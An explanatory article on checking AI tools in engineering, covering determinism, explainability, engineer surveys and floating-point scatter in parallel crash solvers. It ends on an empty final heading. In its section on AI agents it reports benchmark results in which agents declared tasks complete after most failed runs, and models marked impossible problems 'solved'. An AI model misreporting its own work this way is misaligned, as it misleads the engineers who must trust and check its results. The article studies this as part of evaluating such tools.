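# Checking AI Tools in Engineering: Determinism, Explainability and the Verification of Variable Outputs

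## What engineers expect of software, and what AI tools change

Engineers use software to predict how a bridge, an engine part or a circuit will behave before anyone builds it. The main tool is the solver, a program that computes a physical response from stated equations. In structural work it is usually a finite-element program, which divides an object into many small pieces and solves the equations for all of them together. The engineer describes the shape, material, supports and loads, and the solver returns stresses and deflections.

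People who work with solvers come to expect software in general to give repeatable results that they can trace. The *VVUQ Standards Portfolio Brochure* (2026) from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) gives the aim of ASME's simulation standards as results that are "trustworthy, reproducible, and defensible". An engineer expects to get the same number after running the same file twice and, if the number seems doubtful, to trace it back through the input file and the manual to an equation.

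A program is deterministic if it gives exactly the same output whenever all inputs and conditions are the same. Repeatability means agreement between runs on the same machine with the same settings. Reproducibility means agreement across different machines, core counts, software versions or sites, and is harder to achieve.

AI tools can fall short on both repeatability and explanation. An engineer may ask a chatbot the same question twice, get two different numbers, and be unable to trace either one clearly to an equation. Repeatability and explanation are separate from correctness, so neither their presence nor their absence proves whether a tool is right. Each of the three properties needs its own evidence.

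### A beam that anyone can check by hand

A small steel beam shows the difference. It spans 6 m and is simply supported, meaning that each end rests on a support that lets it rotate freely. The section is an IPE 300, a standard European I-shape 300 mm deep. Stad's *Technical data* lists its second moment of area, I, which measures how well the shape resists bending, as 8,356 cm⁴. It lists the elastic section modulus, W, which is used to convert a bending moment into a stress, as 557 cm³. The stiffness of the steel, E, is 210 GPa. The beam carries a uniform load, w, of 20 kN per metre, and the calculation ignores the beam's own weight.

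The total load is 20 × 6 = 120 kN, so each support carries 60 kN. The bending moment is greatest at mid-span:

M = wL²/8 = 20 × 6² / 8 = 90 kNm

Dividing by W gives the stress at the top and bottom edges of the section:

σ = M/W = 90,000,000 N·mm / 557,000 mm³ ≈ 162 MPa

The deflection at mid-span, in newtons and millimetres, is:

δ = 5wL⁴/(384EI) = 5 × 20 × 6,000⁴ / (384 × 210,000 × 83,560,000) ≈ 19.2 mm

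A deterministic program can still be wrong. One that incorrectly treats the 20 kN as the total load on the beam returns 3.2 mm on every run and every machine, a sixth of the correct figure. Another program might return a slightly different figure on each run, always between 19.1 and 19.3 mm, and never be as much as 1% out.

Suppose the client allows 15 mm of deflection. The steady program passes a beam that ought to fail, and will pass it again however often anyone reruns it. The jittery program rejects the beam on every run. Its variation would matter only if the limit fell inside its spread: with a limit of 19.2 mm it would pass the beam on some runs and fail it on others. (A beam that close to its limit deserves a second look whatever the software.)

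The example is slightly simplified because it takes the spread as given. With a real tool, someone has to measure the spread by running the tool many times, and use another method to find how far the results are from the truth. Reruns alone would make the steady program look like the better of the two.

### Verification and validation

Engineers divide the question of whether a simulation is correct into verification and validation. Schwer (2006), in *An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation*, sets out the definitions, which took an ASME committee five years to agree on. Verification establishes that a computational model accurately represents the underlying mathematical model and its solution. Validation establishes how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. In Schwer's words, "verification is the domain of mathematics and validation is the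 domain of physics". ASME has since published its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), which it reaffirmed in 2025.

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) verified its calculation engine on standard textbook cases before using it for anything else. For simply supported and cantilever beams, the maximum deflection, bending moment and stress all came within 1% of the hand formulas. The paper then checked the reference values themselves by rebuilding eight of the ten cases in OpenSeesPy, an open-source finite-element library, and the beam results agreed to within 0.2%. To meet the 1% standard, a solver would have to calculate a deflection between about 19.0 and 19.4 mm for the 6 m beam.

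That exercise was not validation, because nobody loaded a real beam. Schwer's example of validation is an aircraft wing, which an analyst models as a beam clamped rigidly to the fuselage. Engineers then load a real wing and measure how far it bends. If the tip moves further than the model predicts, the arithmetic may still be correct, because the real joint flexes and the model assumes it is rigid. The model of the IPE 300 could be wrong for a similar reason. If the beam's real end connections resist rotation, it will deflect less than the calculated 19.2 mm, even though the hand calculation is correct for a beam whose ends rotate freely.

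Schwer's overview puts verification before validation, because errors left in the program can lead to a false conclusion about whether the model is valid.

"Verification" has a somewhat broader meaning for AI tools, since many of them produce a drawing or a model file, for which no exact solution exists. Verifying such an output means checking that it meets its specification, for example that a hole has the diameter given in the brief.

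### Four questions for each tool

Engineers now encounter three kinds of AI tools. An LLM assistant answers in text using a large language model (LLM), which produces text or code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. An agent is an LLM that carries out a task in several steps by calling other software, such as writing a solver's input file, running the solver and reading the results. A surrogate model learns from simulation or test data to predict a solver's result without running the solver.

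It helps to ask the same four questions about each of them and about the solver. "Bounded" here means that someone can say, before using a result, how far off it might be.

| Tool | Repeatable? | Method inspectable? | Error bounded? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Usually, with the right settings | Yes: stated equations, readable input | Largely, relative to its own equations | If the input is right and the model suits the case |
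| LLM assistant | Often not | In part: the written working is readable | No | Varies by model and problem |
| Agent | The solver step usually, the preparation often not | Yes, if it keeps its files and logs | For the solver step only | If it built the right model |
| Surrogate | Normally | Hardly: the method is a mass of fitted numbers | Only by statistical estimate | Best near its training data |

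**The solver** does well on the first three questions, with some qualifications. Some parallel calculations vary from run to run because of rounding, and Itasca's *Determinism* (2024), a manual page for a family of geotechnical programs, describes a default mode that prevents this but runs somewhat slower. As for error, Schwer's overview divides verification into checks on the code and checks on the particular calculation, and the second kind estimates the error introduced by dividing the problem into pieces. None of these measures catches a wrong input, such as an incorrect load.

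**The LLM assistant** works from the wording of the question. When asked about the beam, it may write out the deflection formula, substitute the numbers and get 19.2 mm, or it may make an error of a power of ten. Because its choice of tokens is usually partly random, the same question can produce either result on different runs.

How often that happens depends heavily on the model and the problem. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave mechanics problems to 14 models, which had to solve them in text without tools. Four models solved all 52 standard problems. On 25 harder ones, which combine effects that textbook shortcuts treat separately, GPT-6-Astra was right every time in three runs. GPT-6-Sol solved 24 of the 25 at least once but only 16 in all three runs, so on eight problems a single run could have been right or wrong. Answers only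 had to be correct to within a tolerance, and their digits and wording could differ between runs, so GPT-6-Astra may well resemble the jittery program, which is not a fault.

The written working is worth reading because an engineer can find flaws there that a program reading only the reply's status field would miss. Yang and Wang also set 30 problems in which one altered value or assumption made the situation impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. Three recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the text described the flaw and gave an answer to a corrected problem, but the status was still "solved".

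An assistant's mistakes can be of any size, because it can get the principle wrong as well as the arithmetic. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) quotes a reply that shared a load equally between two supports although the load sat directly over one of them. Newer models have long since overtaken the one tested, Llama 3.3 70B, but the comparison between two ways of using it is still useful. As an assistant, across 500 runs for each position of the load, the model averaged between 73% and 94% correct on simply supported beams, depending on the type of loading, and did far worse on some beams with an overhang. When it instead wrote OpenSeesPy code, which the researchers' system ran automatically, accuracy on the same set of beam problems rose above 99%.

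**The agent** is that second arrangement. It hands the arithmetic to a solver, which provides repeatability and error control, but the structural model given to the solver can still vary. In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran nine LLMs as structural-engineering agents, three times each on 50 standard tasks. Single runs succeeded 82.9% of the time, but only 67.3% of LLM-task pairs succeeded in all three runs. Their system also links the structural model, validation records and solver output, so an engineer can inspect each step. This gives the engineer better access to the work than an assistant's prose does, and arguably better than many human analysts' records do.

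An AI agent can leave a complete record of its work and still have done the wrong job. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 26 engineering programs, using automatic checkers that reopened the files and measured their contents. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100, though this figure may date quickly because Yang and Wang's test already includes a newer Opus. Claude Opus 5 declared the task complete at the end of 74% of its failed runs, and the runner-up, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 87%. In one failed run, the agent defined a load as a pressure where the task required a force, an input that a solver will process as exactly and repeatably as the correct one.

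**The surrogate**, unlike the other tools, is usually deterministic, so "AI" does not always mean "non-deterministic". Training fixes the numbers inside the network, and each prediction is then one pass of arithmetic from input to output. The surrogate in *Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities* (2026), for example, replaces a slow nuclear simulation with a single forward pass. Because a surrogate does not choose tokens by chance, the same input on the same machine will normally give the same output. NASA engineers writing about evidence for machine-learned components in aircraft also concentrate on fixed networks, ones that are "static and trained offline". Some methods of estimating a surrogate's uncertainty use random sampling, however, so a developer can introduce variation on purpose.

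So a surrogate can easily give the same wrong answer on every run. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a surrogate inherits the limitations of the simulations that trained it and adds its own approximation error. For example, a network trained on thousands of solver runs for beams between 3 m and 8 m long might return 19.3 mm for the 6 m beam, which is fine. Doubling the span to 12 m, outside the training range, under the same load per metre multiplies the deflection by sixteen, to about 308 mm, but nothing in the training ensures that the network's answer will be close to that.

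A large enough network can approximate practically any relationship, but, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) notes, the theorems that prove this do not guarantee accuracy on data the network has not seen. Developers therefore attach estimates of uncertainty, which are useful but weaker than a bound on the error. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of estimating uncertainty on aerodynamics and crash simulations. They found useful intervals on some of the data, but the ranking of the methods changed with the dataset and the measure of success.

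### What counts as an explanation

Explainability is the usual word for whether a particular person can understand a tool, which is a separate question from whether the tool is inspectable. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and debated the competing definitions in a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. They concluded that a system is explainable, with respect to some aspect of it, to some addressee, in some context, if and only if there is an explainer whose information enables the addressee to understand that aspect in that context.

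In the beam example, the system might be an assistant that has returned 19.2 mm, and the aspect might be its choice of the formula for a simply supported beam over the one for a beam with clamped ends. The addressee is the engineer who has to sign the calculation, and the context is a design check with the drawings available. The explainer could be the assistant itself, but the definition also allows a separate program or a colleague. A tool is therefore explainable only with respect to a particular aspect, addressee and context. A log that satisfies the tool's developer, for example, may mean nothing to the engineer. In *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) apply the definition to AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. Such a tool has to give requirements engineers enough information to understand why it generated a given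 diagram, within their own project and its regulations.

The formula does not explicitly require the information to be true. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) proposes adding that condition, so that only provably correct information that measurably helps someone's understanding would count as an explanation. Arguably, the formula already implies this, because false information never produces real understanding. Either way, an explanation can be true even when the result is wrong. The steady program could produce an accurate log showing that it took 20 kN as the total load and spread it over 6 m. If an engineer thought to read the log, they would understand exactly how the program arrived at 3.2 mm and would probably spot the mistake.

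## Why engineers distrust AI tools

Engineers may distrust an AI tool because its answers vary, because nobody can trace them to a source, or because nobody knows how often they are wrong. They may also worry about blame, or that checking the answers will take longer than doing the job by hand. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved, so it helps to know which complaints engineers have and how good the evidence is for each.

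### Ten requirements engineers

Shah and colleagues interviewed ten requirements engineers, who set out what a system must do and make sure the design does it. They worked in aerospace, cars, medical devices, energy, telecoms and industrial automation. All ten had used AI tools, such as DiagramGPT and ChatGPT, to turn written requirements into diagrams of a system's parts and the messages that pass between them, but three had since stopped using the tools.

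The tools gave teams draft diagrams within minutes. But nine of the ten engineers complained of unexplained outputs, and many of their examples were omissions or errors. A medical-device engineer's requirements said the system should pause, but the diagram left the pause out. A car-manufacturing engineer's diagram lacked interactions between the braking system and the central controller. Neither engineer got a reason for the omission. An energy engineer pointed out that a load balancer redistributes power in an electricity grid but network traffic in ordinary software, a difference the tools tended to miss.

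So the engineers checked everything by hand. They traced diagrams back to the source text, drew their own reference diagrams to compare with the tool's, and held review meetings with safety specialists. Some spent weeks on this, and on one telecoms project a design phase planned for two weeks took nearly six. An engineer in industrial automation said that double-checking took longer than doing the work manually from the start. The energy engineer's team did not show the outputs to outside stakeholders "because we can't explain them properly".

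The engineers put automatic source tracing first when asked what would help. One imagined clicking on a component to see which requirement it came from, and another thought tracing could save days or even weeks of work. They also wanted explanations of the tools' choices that fit the industry. For example, a tool that suggests removing a synchronisation step as inefficient should add that industrial control systems need the redundancy for safety. Other requests included tools adapted to each field's vocabulary and architecture, built-in checks against standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and ISO 13485 for medical devices, version control, comments on the diagram, and updates that do not require regenerating the whole diagram.

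The participants blamed the delays on the lack of explanation and not on the tools themselves, which is only partly convincing. A diagram without the required pause is wrong even if the tool explains it, and clicking on components would not reveal the omission because the missing pause has no component to click on. Several engineers already had a better way to find omissions, a traceability matrix. This is a table that links each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, so a requirement with nothing beside it is easy to spot. Much of what the study classifies as explainability is therefore a complaint about correctness, and explanations would help mainly by making the errors quicker to find.

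The study used a small convenience sample, recruited through LinkedIn from industries with unusually strict demands for explanation. It relied on what participants remembered, without observing them at work. One part of the interview was specifically about problems with unexplained outputs, which probably encouraged that complaint. The paper's later statement that validation took three times longer than planned seems to be based on the single telecoms project. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, especially since they include people who gave up on the tools, but they cannot show how common the problems are.

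### What the surveys add

Omni Calculator, a website of online calculators, surveyed 403 engineers and engineering students in the United States in January and February 2026. *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* (Buntz, 2026) reports that 86.1% of respondents used AI in their work or studies. Of those 347 users, 88.8% trusted its results only with verification, 5.8% trusted them without hesitation and 5.5% did not trust them at all.

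Respondents' main concern was accuracy and reliability, named by 295 of them (85%). Data privacy or security came next with 205, then ethical or safety risks with 184. Only 100 (29%) named lack of explainability. Respondents could choose up to three concerns, so the other 71% may also have been concerned about explainability, but other concerns mattered more to them.

About 52% of the users said they checked results with a quick hand calculation, and 29% consulted a manual or textbook. Another 14% accepted the result if the reasoning and steps looked correct, so they treated a plausible explanation as proof of a correct answer.

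The survey behind these figures mixes students with professionals, and the students may well push up the adoption figure. *First Year Engineering Students Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) found that nearly all of the 818 first-year students it surveyed used AI. Omni Calculator also has an interest in the result, since its *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026) ends by recommending the company's own calculators, including one for beam deflection, as a remedy for AI's trouble with precise mathematics.

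The same report describes the 88.8% as engineers who "verify every result", but they said only that they trust a result after verification, and people do not always act on such an attitude. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) describes a King's College London survey in which less than half of students said they regularly checked AI output. Software engineers may be no better. Engineering Leadership's *96% Engineers Don’t Fully Trust AI Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It* takes the figures in its title from a survey of 1,149 technology workers by Sonar, a software company.

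Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on who is asked and how the question is worded. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported that only 27% of 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals surveyed by Bluebeam, a software supplier, used AI in their operations. SimScale's *The State of Engineering AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 350 senior engineering leaders at organisations with more than 1,000 employees and found 80% experimenting with pilots and 9% with mature programmes. SimScale sells AI-based simulation software, so it benefits if readers feel they are falling behind. The figures are compatible, since staff can ask ChatGPT about their calculations even if their firm has no AI in its operations.

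The wording of a question can also change which concern ranks first. In *A Transformative Era*, a survey report from the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), 85% of respondents identified transparency as a key area to address. Omni Calculator's figure was 29%, but it is much easier to agree that transparency matters than to pick it as one of your three main concerns. NCSEA also gives no sample size.

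### Which objections hold up

**Outputs vary between runs**, as the repeated tests of LLM assistants and agents have shown, but it is less clear whether this explains much of engineers' distrust. *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 interviews at 28 companies and finds that determinism mattered a great deal to engineers. The head of manufacturing at a defence technology company said that with a deterministic system he could control the outputs by controlling the inputs. But the engineers quoted on this point argue from principle, and do not describe a design that went wrong because two runs differed.

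When engineers complain that AI tools aren't deterministic, they sometimes also mean that they can't inspect how the tools work. An engineer at a defence robotics company valued deterministic software because, after a malfunction, he could replay the data and find the line of code that had caused it. Repeatability let him replay the malfunction, but to find the line he also needed a method he could inspect. A surrogate model would normally reproduce the malfunction exactly, but it would have no faulty line to find.

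**The lack of a traceable source** is a better-supported objection, at least where an engineer must justify the work to someone else. The team that kept its diagrams from outside stakeholders lost part of the tool's benefit, whether or not the diagrams were right. Several of the people Edwards and colleagues interviewed wanted logs of outputs, replayable tool actions, and a record of exactly what the AI had changed. In regulated industries, a company may need such records to keep its certification. Omni Calculator's figures suggest that the objection matters less to engineers in general, perhaps because many of them can check a number without knowing where it came from.

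**An unknown error rate** is the objection with the broadest support. Accuracy came first among Omni Calculator's respondents by a wide margin, and Beddoes found that early-career civil engineers valued AI for routine tasks but had concerns about its reliability. Engineers can object to not knowing how often a tool is wrong even if its errors are rare. An Autodesk engineer told Edwards and colleagues that a company has to benchmark a tool's accuracy "and know how accurate it's going to be", and an employee of a defence startup wanted a way to compare it with ground truth (answers already known to be correct). A published benchmark only partly meets that need, because a model that solved every standard mechanics problem may still go wrong on an unusual connection in a particular building. Measuring the error rate would address this objection fairly directly, whereas some of the others have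 no such remedy.

**Personal liability** for AI-assisted work rests with the engineer under professional rules, but there is little evidence so far that AI has increased it. ASCE's policy (2024) says that civil engineers must remain responsible for their work and that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and two other professional bodies survey liability insurers every year. NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) reports that most underwriters did not yet use AI as a criterion, though they had begun to ask firms how they review AI-assisted work. The underwriters' main message was that a licensed professional must verify this work, just as they would an intern's.

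ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, comes to a similar view after 21 interviews with engineering leaders, clients, lawyers, insurers and others. Legal experts said that liability arises when engineers fail to review AI-assisted work properly, and not merely because an AI tool made a mistake. A couple of participants did note that litigation over such work is beginning to evolve. Liability is a good reason to check a tool's output, but it is no evidence about whether the output is right. (How much checking professional responsibility demands depends on the use.)

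The evidence conflicts most on **whether checking takes more time than the tool saves**. Some of the requirements engineers reported losing time, but 93.4% of the AI users in Omni Calculator's survey said that AI had saved them time. Both findings rest on people's own estimates, and neither study timed the same task with and without the tool. The telecoms project overran its plan, but nobody knows how long the work would have taken by hand.

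Both groups may be right, because their tasks differ. A tool saves time only if prompting, checking and repairing together take less time than doing the job by hand. For the 6 m beam, an engineer can check a deflection of 19.2 mm in a minute with the standard formula. But a manager at a defence contractor told Edwards and colleagues that requirements documents run from 50 to 1,000 pages. Someone has to read every page to be sure that a diagram has left nothing out. Whether a tool saves time therefore probably depends as much on how easy its output is to check as on how good the tool is.

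### When distrust goes too far

Distrust can also do harm. One leader whom Edwards and colleagues interviewed sorted staff into enthusiasts who expect AI to work on everything, sceptics who abandon it after one failure, and pragmatic users who know its limits. When outputs vary, a single run is weak evidence about a tool, so it is a mistake either to abandon it after one failure or to accept it after one success. Judgments about AI tools also go out of date. The three requirements engineers who stopped may well have been right about the tools they had, but they may not be right about current ones.

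Engineers may also hold AI to a standard that people do not meet. An engineer at a large firm told Edwards and colleagues that he would not want to train an AI on expert designs, because one of the firm's best engineers "was making a lot of stuff up". Human engineers give different answers on different days and cannot always say where a judgement came from. Companies have long had procedures to deal with this. NASA holds a preliminary design review, a critical design review and a test readiness review, and one of its engineers saw no reason to abandon them because of AI. A manager at a defence contractor said AI decisions go through the same checkpoints as human ones.

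Nearly all of the people ACEC Research Institute interviewed acknowledged that AI makes things up, but very few considered this the profession's greatest concern. Engineering leaders wanted to treat AI with the scepticism they already apply to structural analysis software. A public infrastructure owner, who did not much mind whether engineers used AI, said, "I care whether the answer is right."

This is a good case for conditional trust, but it assumes that existing reviews will catch the errors AI tools make, and they may not. The NASA engineer expected to need additional reviews, some of them automated, because AI will produce complex designs faster. One missing interaction in a neat diagram is already hard to see, and ACEC Research Institute expects the remaining errors to become harder to see as AI work becomes more accurate and persuasive.

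Conditional trust also depends on colleagues doing the checks. *Engineers and AI* (Ojo, 2026), based on interviews with 23 practising engineers in the United States, describes early-career engineers who use AI selectively but often worry that others will misuse it or rely on it too much. They had little formal guidance. NCSEA likewise found that only about 26% of its respondents worked for organisations with a formal AI policy.

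The right amount of distrust also depends on how much harm an error would do. Cyvl, a company that uses AI to inspect roads, can tolerate some mistakes in rating a pothole's severity, because the repair takes a crew similar effort either way. One of its customers still hesitated to adopt the tool. According to Edwards and colleagues, the customer was persuaded after learning that they could download the exact data behind the results and validate it in their own software.

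## How repeatable conventional engineering software is

Engineers who object to AI tools' varying answers are usually comparing them with a solver. A solver does return the same number every time for a small calculation on one processor core, such as the 6 m beam. Results are less repeatable for large models that run on many cores. Some crash simulations have produced noticeably different damage from the same input file, and solver vendors describe the effect in their manuals.

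### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The machine rounds the result of each operation to fit, so a sum can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. This is called floating-point non-associativity, because (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c).

Wainscott and Han worked on LS-DYNA, a solver that car makers use for crash simulation. Their paper *Processor Count Independent Results* (2017) uses an imaginary machine to show how the order of addition can change the result. The machine keeps four significant digits and drops the rest. If it adds 101.0, 1.009 and 0.0910 in that order, the first two make 102.009, which it stores as 102.0. Adding 0.0910 makes 102.091, which it also stores as 102.0. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.100, and adding 101.0 gives 102.1, which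 is the exact sum.

The example works only if the machine drops the surplus digits. Most real machines round to the nearest value, so they would store 102.091 as 102.1 and both orders would give the same answer. With other numbers, the order still matters even when the machine rounds. If a four-digit machine starts with 100.0 and adds 0.04 twice, it rounds back to 100.0 each time. If it adds the two small numbers to each other first, it gets 100.08 and stores 100.1. NVIDIA, which makes graphics processors, gives a similar example in the binary arithmetic that real processors use. Both answers in NVIDIA's example comply with the standard that virtually all mainstream computers follow.

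Real machines keep many more than four digits, so the effect on one sum is tiny. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) ran the same parallel sum ten times and got five different results, which agreed to 15 significant digits. When they fixed the order of the additions, all ten results were identical.

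### Why parallel solvers change the order

To use many cores, a solver usually splits the model into domains and gives one to each core. Neighbouring domains share the points on their boundary, so the solver must add forces from several cores at each of those points. In an early parallel version of LS-DYNA, each core processed data as soon as it arrived. This was fast, but arrival times fluctuated slightly, so the same model run twice on the same number of cores generally gave two different answers. According to Wainscott and Han, there was no reason to call one correct and the other wrong. However, the variation made engineering decisions harder and slowed debugging, because some bugs appeared only once in ten runs.

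The developers fixed this by making each core process its messages in a set order. But changing the number of cores still moves the domain boundaries and regroups the sums. It can also change the program's decisions. For example, the solver works out which surfaces are touching by looking for the piece of surface closest to a given point. If two pieces are equally close, it may take whichever it finds first, which depends on how it has divided up the model.

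These differences matter little in a stable calculation. Ansys' *A Note About Data Noise with Parallel Processing*, written for an additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) simulation tool, gives the expected noise as about 0.00001 mm in a displacement of 1 mm. At that rate, the beam's 19.2 mm deflection would change by about 0.0002 mm. But the differences can be appreciable if the simulation is numerically unstable and fails to converge on a solution. Ansys' *Troubleshooting* gives a similar warning about noise in its general structural solver.

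Crash simulations are especially sensitive because they advance through tens of thousands of tiny time steps, each starting from the result of the one before. The manual for Abaqus, another widely used solver, warns that a very small difference in force at one step can noticeably change later steps, particularly when something buckles. For example, a thin ruler pressed from both ends may buckle to the left or right depending on a very slight push.

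### Crash models that magnify small differences

The best-known case is a simulation of a BMW, modelled with about 60,000 elements, hitting a fixed wall at 30 mph. Thole and Mei (2003), in *Reasons for Scatter in Crash Simulation Results*, compared 16 runs of the same input file on a parallel computer. The position of the same point on the crashed car differed by up to 14 cm between runs. Results like this kept car makers from using such computers for crash simulation for several years.

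Thole and Mei used software that compares the runs at every point and time step. They traced the differences around the driver's feet at 80 milliseconds back to a longitudinal rail, a structural member running from front to back, at 28 milliseconds. The rail could buckle in two ways, and rounding was enough to determine which. Several small changes to that part of the rail made the results much more stable, and Thole and Mei concluded that a slight redesign gives stable results on parallel machines.

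The scatter was therefore informative about the car, because a real rail so evenly balanced between two ways of buckling may also respond to small differences in sheet thickness or impact angle. In a second model, of a Dodge Neon, Thole and Mei deliberately varied the barrier's position by about 20 mm over 12 runs. Intrusion into the footwell varied by more than 3 cm, because the engine block struck the axle at slightly different heights and the axle slid up the block differently.

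Scatter can also come from a fault in the program. The software mishandled two overlapping parts behind the Neon's front bumper, separating them differently on different runs. Parts there ended up 3 cm apart, but this had no essential effect on the intrusion. An engineer who sees scatter therefore has to find out whether the car or the calculation is unstable.

Newer software still has this problem. Young and Zeguer (2024), in *Numerical Noise in LS-DYNA*, ran a Jaguar Land Rover model of about 3.5 million elements on six different numbers of cores, from 8 to 128. Dash intrusion, the distance the dashboard area moves into the cabin, ranged from 137.6 to 143.8 mm. They then added a 60 g toy duck to the model of the car, which weighs about 2.8 tonnes, and moved the duck around. It was much too light to affect the crash, but its 2,000 elements shifted the domain boundaries, and dash intrusion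 varied by 9.2 mm.

This scatter makes it hard to compare two designs. The standard deviation of dash intrusion in those runs was 2.2 mm. If the runs scatter independently, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.2 × √2, or about 3.1 mm. If a new bracket seems to cut the intrusion by 4 mm, the change may therefore come only from the bracket moving the domain boundaries. Averaging ten runs of each design would reduce this standard deviation to about 1 mm, but would require twenty simulations. Young and Zeguer suggest that comparisons of noise-sensitive outputs may need a statistical approach.

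They also found a source of variation that has nothing to do with core counts. Tightening the bolts in the model left the car body vibrating slightly before the crash. When they moved the barrier further away, the car reached it at a different point in the vibration, and dash intrusion varied by 13.7 mm across six runs. Young and Zeguer leave open whether the solver, the modelling practice or the physical design is ultimately responsible for the noise. (They set up the model to demonstrate scatter, and it does not predict how a real car would perform.)

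### A human body model on five computers

In *Numerical Reproducibility of Human Body Model Crash Simulations*, Östh, Pipkorn and Forsberg (2021) separated the effect of the computer from that of the core count. Their model represents an average-sized man in a car seat, with detailed ribs, spine and brain. They ran it in LS-DYNA on five computer systems at Volvo Cars, the safety supplier Autoliv and Chalmers University of Technology.

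Repeated runs on the same system with the same number of cores gave the same results. When all five systems used 64 cores, their results agreed to about four significant digits, with a few small exceptions such as a head injury score of 713 on some systems and 714 on others. The choice of processor and communication software therefore hardly affected the results.

The results scattered when the researchers varied the core count. They measured the scatter with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In a full frontal crash, it was between 0.3% and 5.7% for the main outputs of the updated model. In an oblique crash, it was 33.7% for a head injury measure called HIC15, which ranged from 455 to 1,028 over five runs. The head slid off the airbag in this crash, and in some runs but not others it then hit the occupant's own arm, the door trim or the steering wheel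 rim hard. With any pass mark between 455 and 1,028, the same car would have passed on some core counts and failed on others.

Chest compression in the same oblique runs varied by less than 1%, so it would be misleading to call the solver, or even this one simulation, repeatable or unrepeatable as a whole. An engineer has to consider the repeatability of the particular output that the decision depends on.

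Better modelling made some results more repeatable, but not all. The researchers cut the body model's contact definitions, which tell the solver which surfaces may touch, from 160 to 43. They also added damping and made other changes. In the oblique crash, variation in brain strain fell from 9–13% to 5–6%, but variation in HIC15 rose from about 10% to 33.7%. With only five runs of each version, it is hard to know how much of that rise is due to chance.

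These findings matter outside research because Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, accepts some simulation results as evidence. Euro NCAP's *Pedestrian Human Model Certification* (2026) requires car makers to use the same solver version, precision and number of processors to certify a pedestrian model and to assess a car with it. If they cannot keep the platform or processor count constant, they must run test cases with varying counts and show that the results are comparable. The rule is sensible but cannot remove all the scatter because, as Östh and colleagues point out, putting the certified body model in front of a different car changes how the solver divides up the whole simulation, just as the duck did.

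### What the repeatability settings cost

Running on a single core is the surest way to get the same answer twice, and Ansys confirms that it should make successive runs identical. But a big model takes far too long to run this way. The Jaguar Land Rover simulation took over 37 hours even on 8 cores, compared with less than 6 hours on 128.

Vendors therefore offer settings that control the order of the work while still using multiple cores. Ansys' *Running a Distributed Solution* describes one for the shared-memory version of LS-DYNA, which runs on the cores of a single machine. The distributed version, which can spread a model over many machines, has its fixed message order. It also has an option, still under development in 2017, that gives the same result on any number of cores. Wainscott and Han tested this option on two sheet-metal forming models with 13 different core counts, and the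 results they compared were identical for every count.

| Control | Cost | What can still change the result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-DYNA, shared memory: consistency setting | Up to 15% more processor time | A new release, or a switch to the distributed version | Ansys |
| LS-DYNA, distributed: fixed message order | Some waiting between cores | A new core count, or an edit that moves the domain boundaries | Wainscott and Han |
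| LS-DYNA, distributed: same result on any core count | About 10% more time in the two tests | Features that the option does not support | Wainscott and Han |
| Abaqus/Explicit: constant number of domains | Slightly more computing as the number of domains rises | A different number of domains | Abaqus |
| Graphics processors: same sum on any model of processor | 20–30% more time for large sums | Operations other than sums and similar reductions | NVIDIA |

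In Itasca's geotechnical programs, deterministic mode gives the same answer regardless of the number of processors or their relative speed. Turning it off makes 3DEC about 10% faster and PFC3D about 15% faster. Itasca advises users who turn it off to archive their results along with the input files, because the input alone will no longer reproduce them. Itasca may also be unable to help with a fault that disappears when the user turns deterministic mode back on.

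Radioss, a crash solver from Altair, has a similar option. Altair's *Parallelism* states that the option guarantees identical results on any number of processors, but only within the same release and on the same type of computer. The guarantee excludes models with incompatible kinematic conditions, meaning constraints that impose conflicting motions on the same point. Altair's */PARITH* adds that the option is unavailable for implicit analysis, a different solution method that engineers often use for slow or static loads.

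No setting keeps results constant across software releases, and such a setting would be undesirable because it would preserve errors. Ansys (2023) tells LS-DYNA users that different releases often give different results, partly because developers fix defects. An engineer who reruns an old file in a new release may therefore get a different number because the old one was wrong. Ansys advises users to choose either the shared-memory or the distributed version and stick with it, and never to change the core count in the distributed version.

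The slowdown can also be much larger than 10 or 15%. *General framework for re-assuring numerical reliability in parallel Krylov solvers* (2023) cites tests in which Intel's reproducibility option made summing large arrays take almost twice as long. The option also does not guarantee that the sum is correctly rounded. *Reproducibility, accuracy and performance of the Feltor code and library* (2018) describes how developers made their plasma simulation repeat to the last bit, but it rejects the idea that the repeatable solution is "any more physically or numerically reasonable" than the earlier one.

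### Solver scatter and LLM variation

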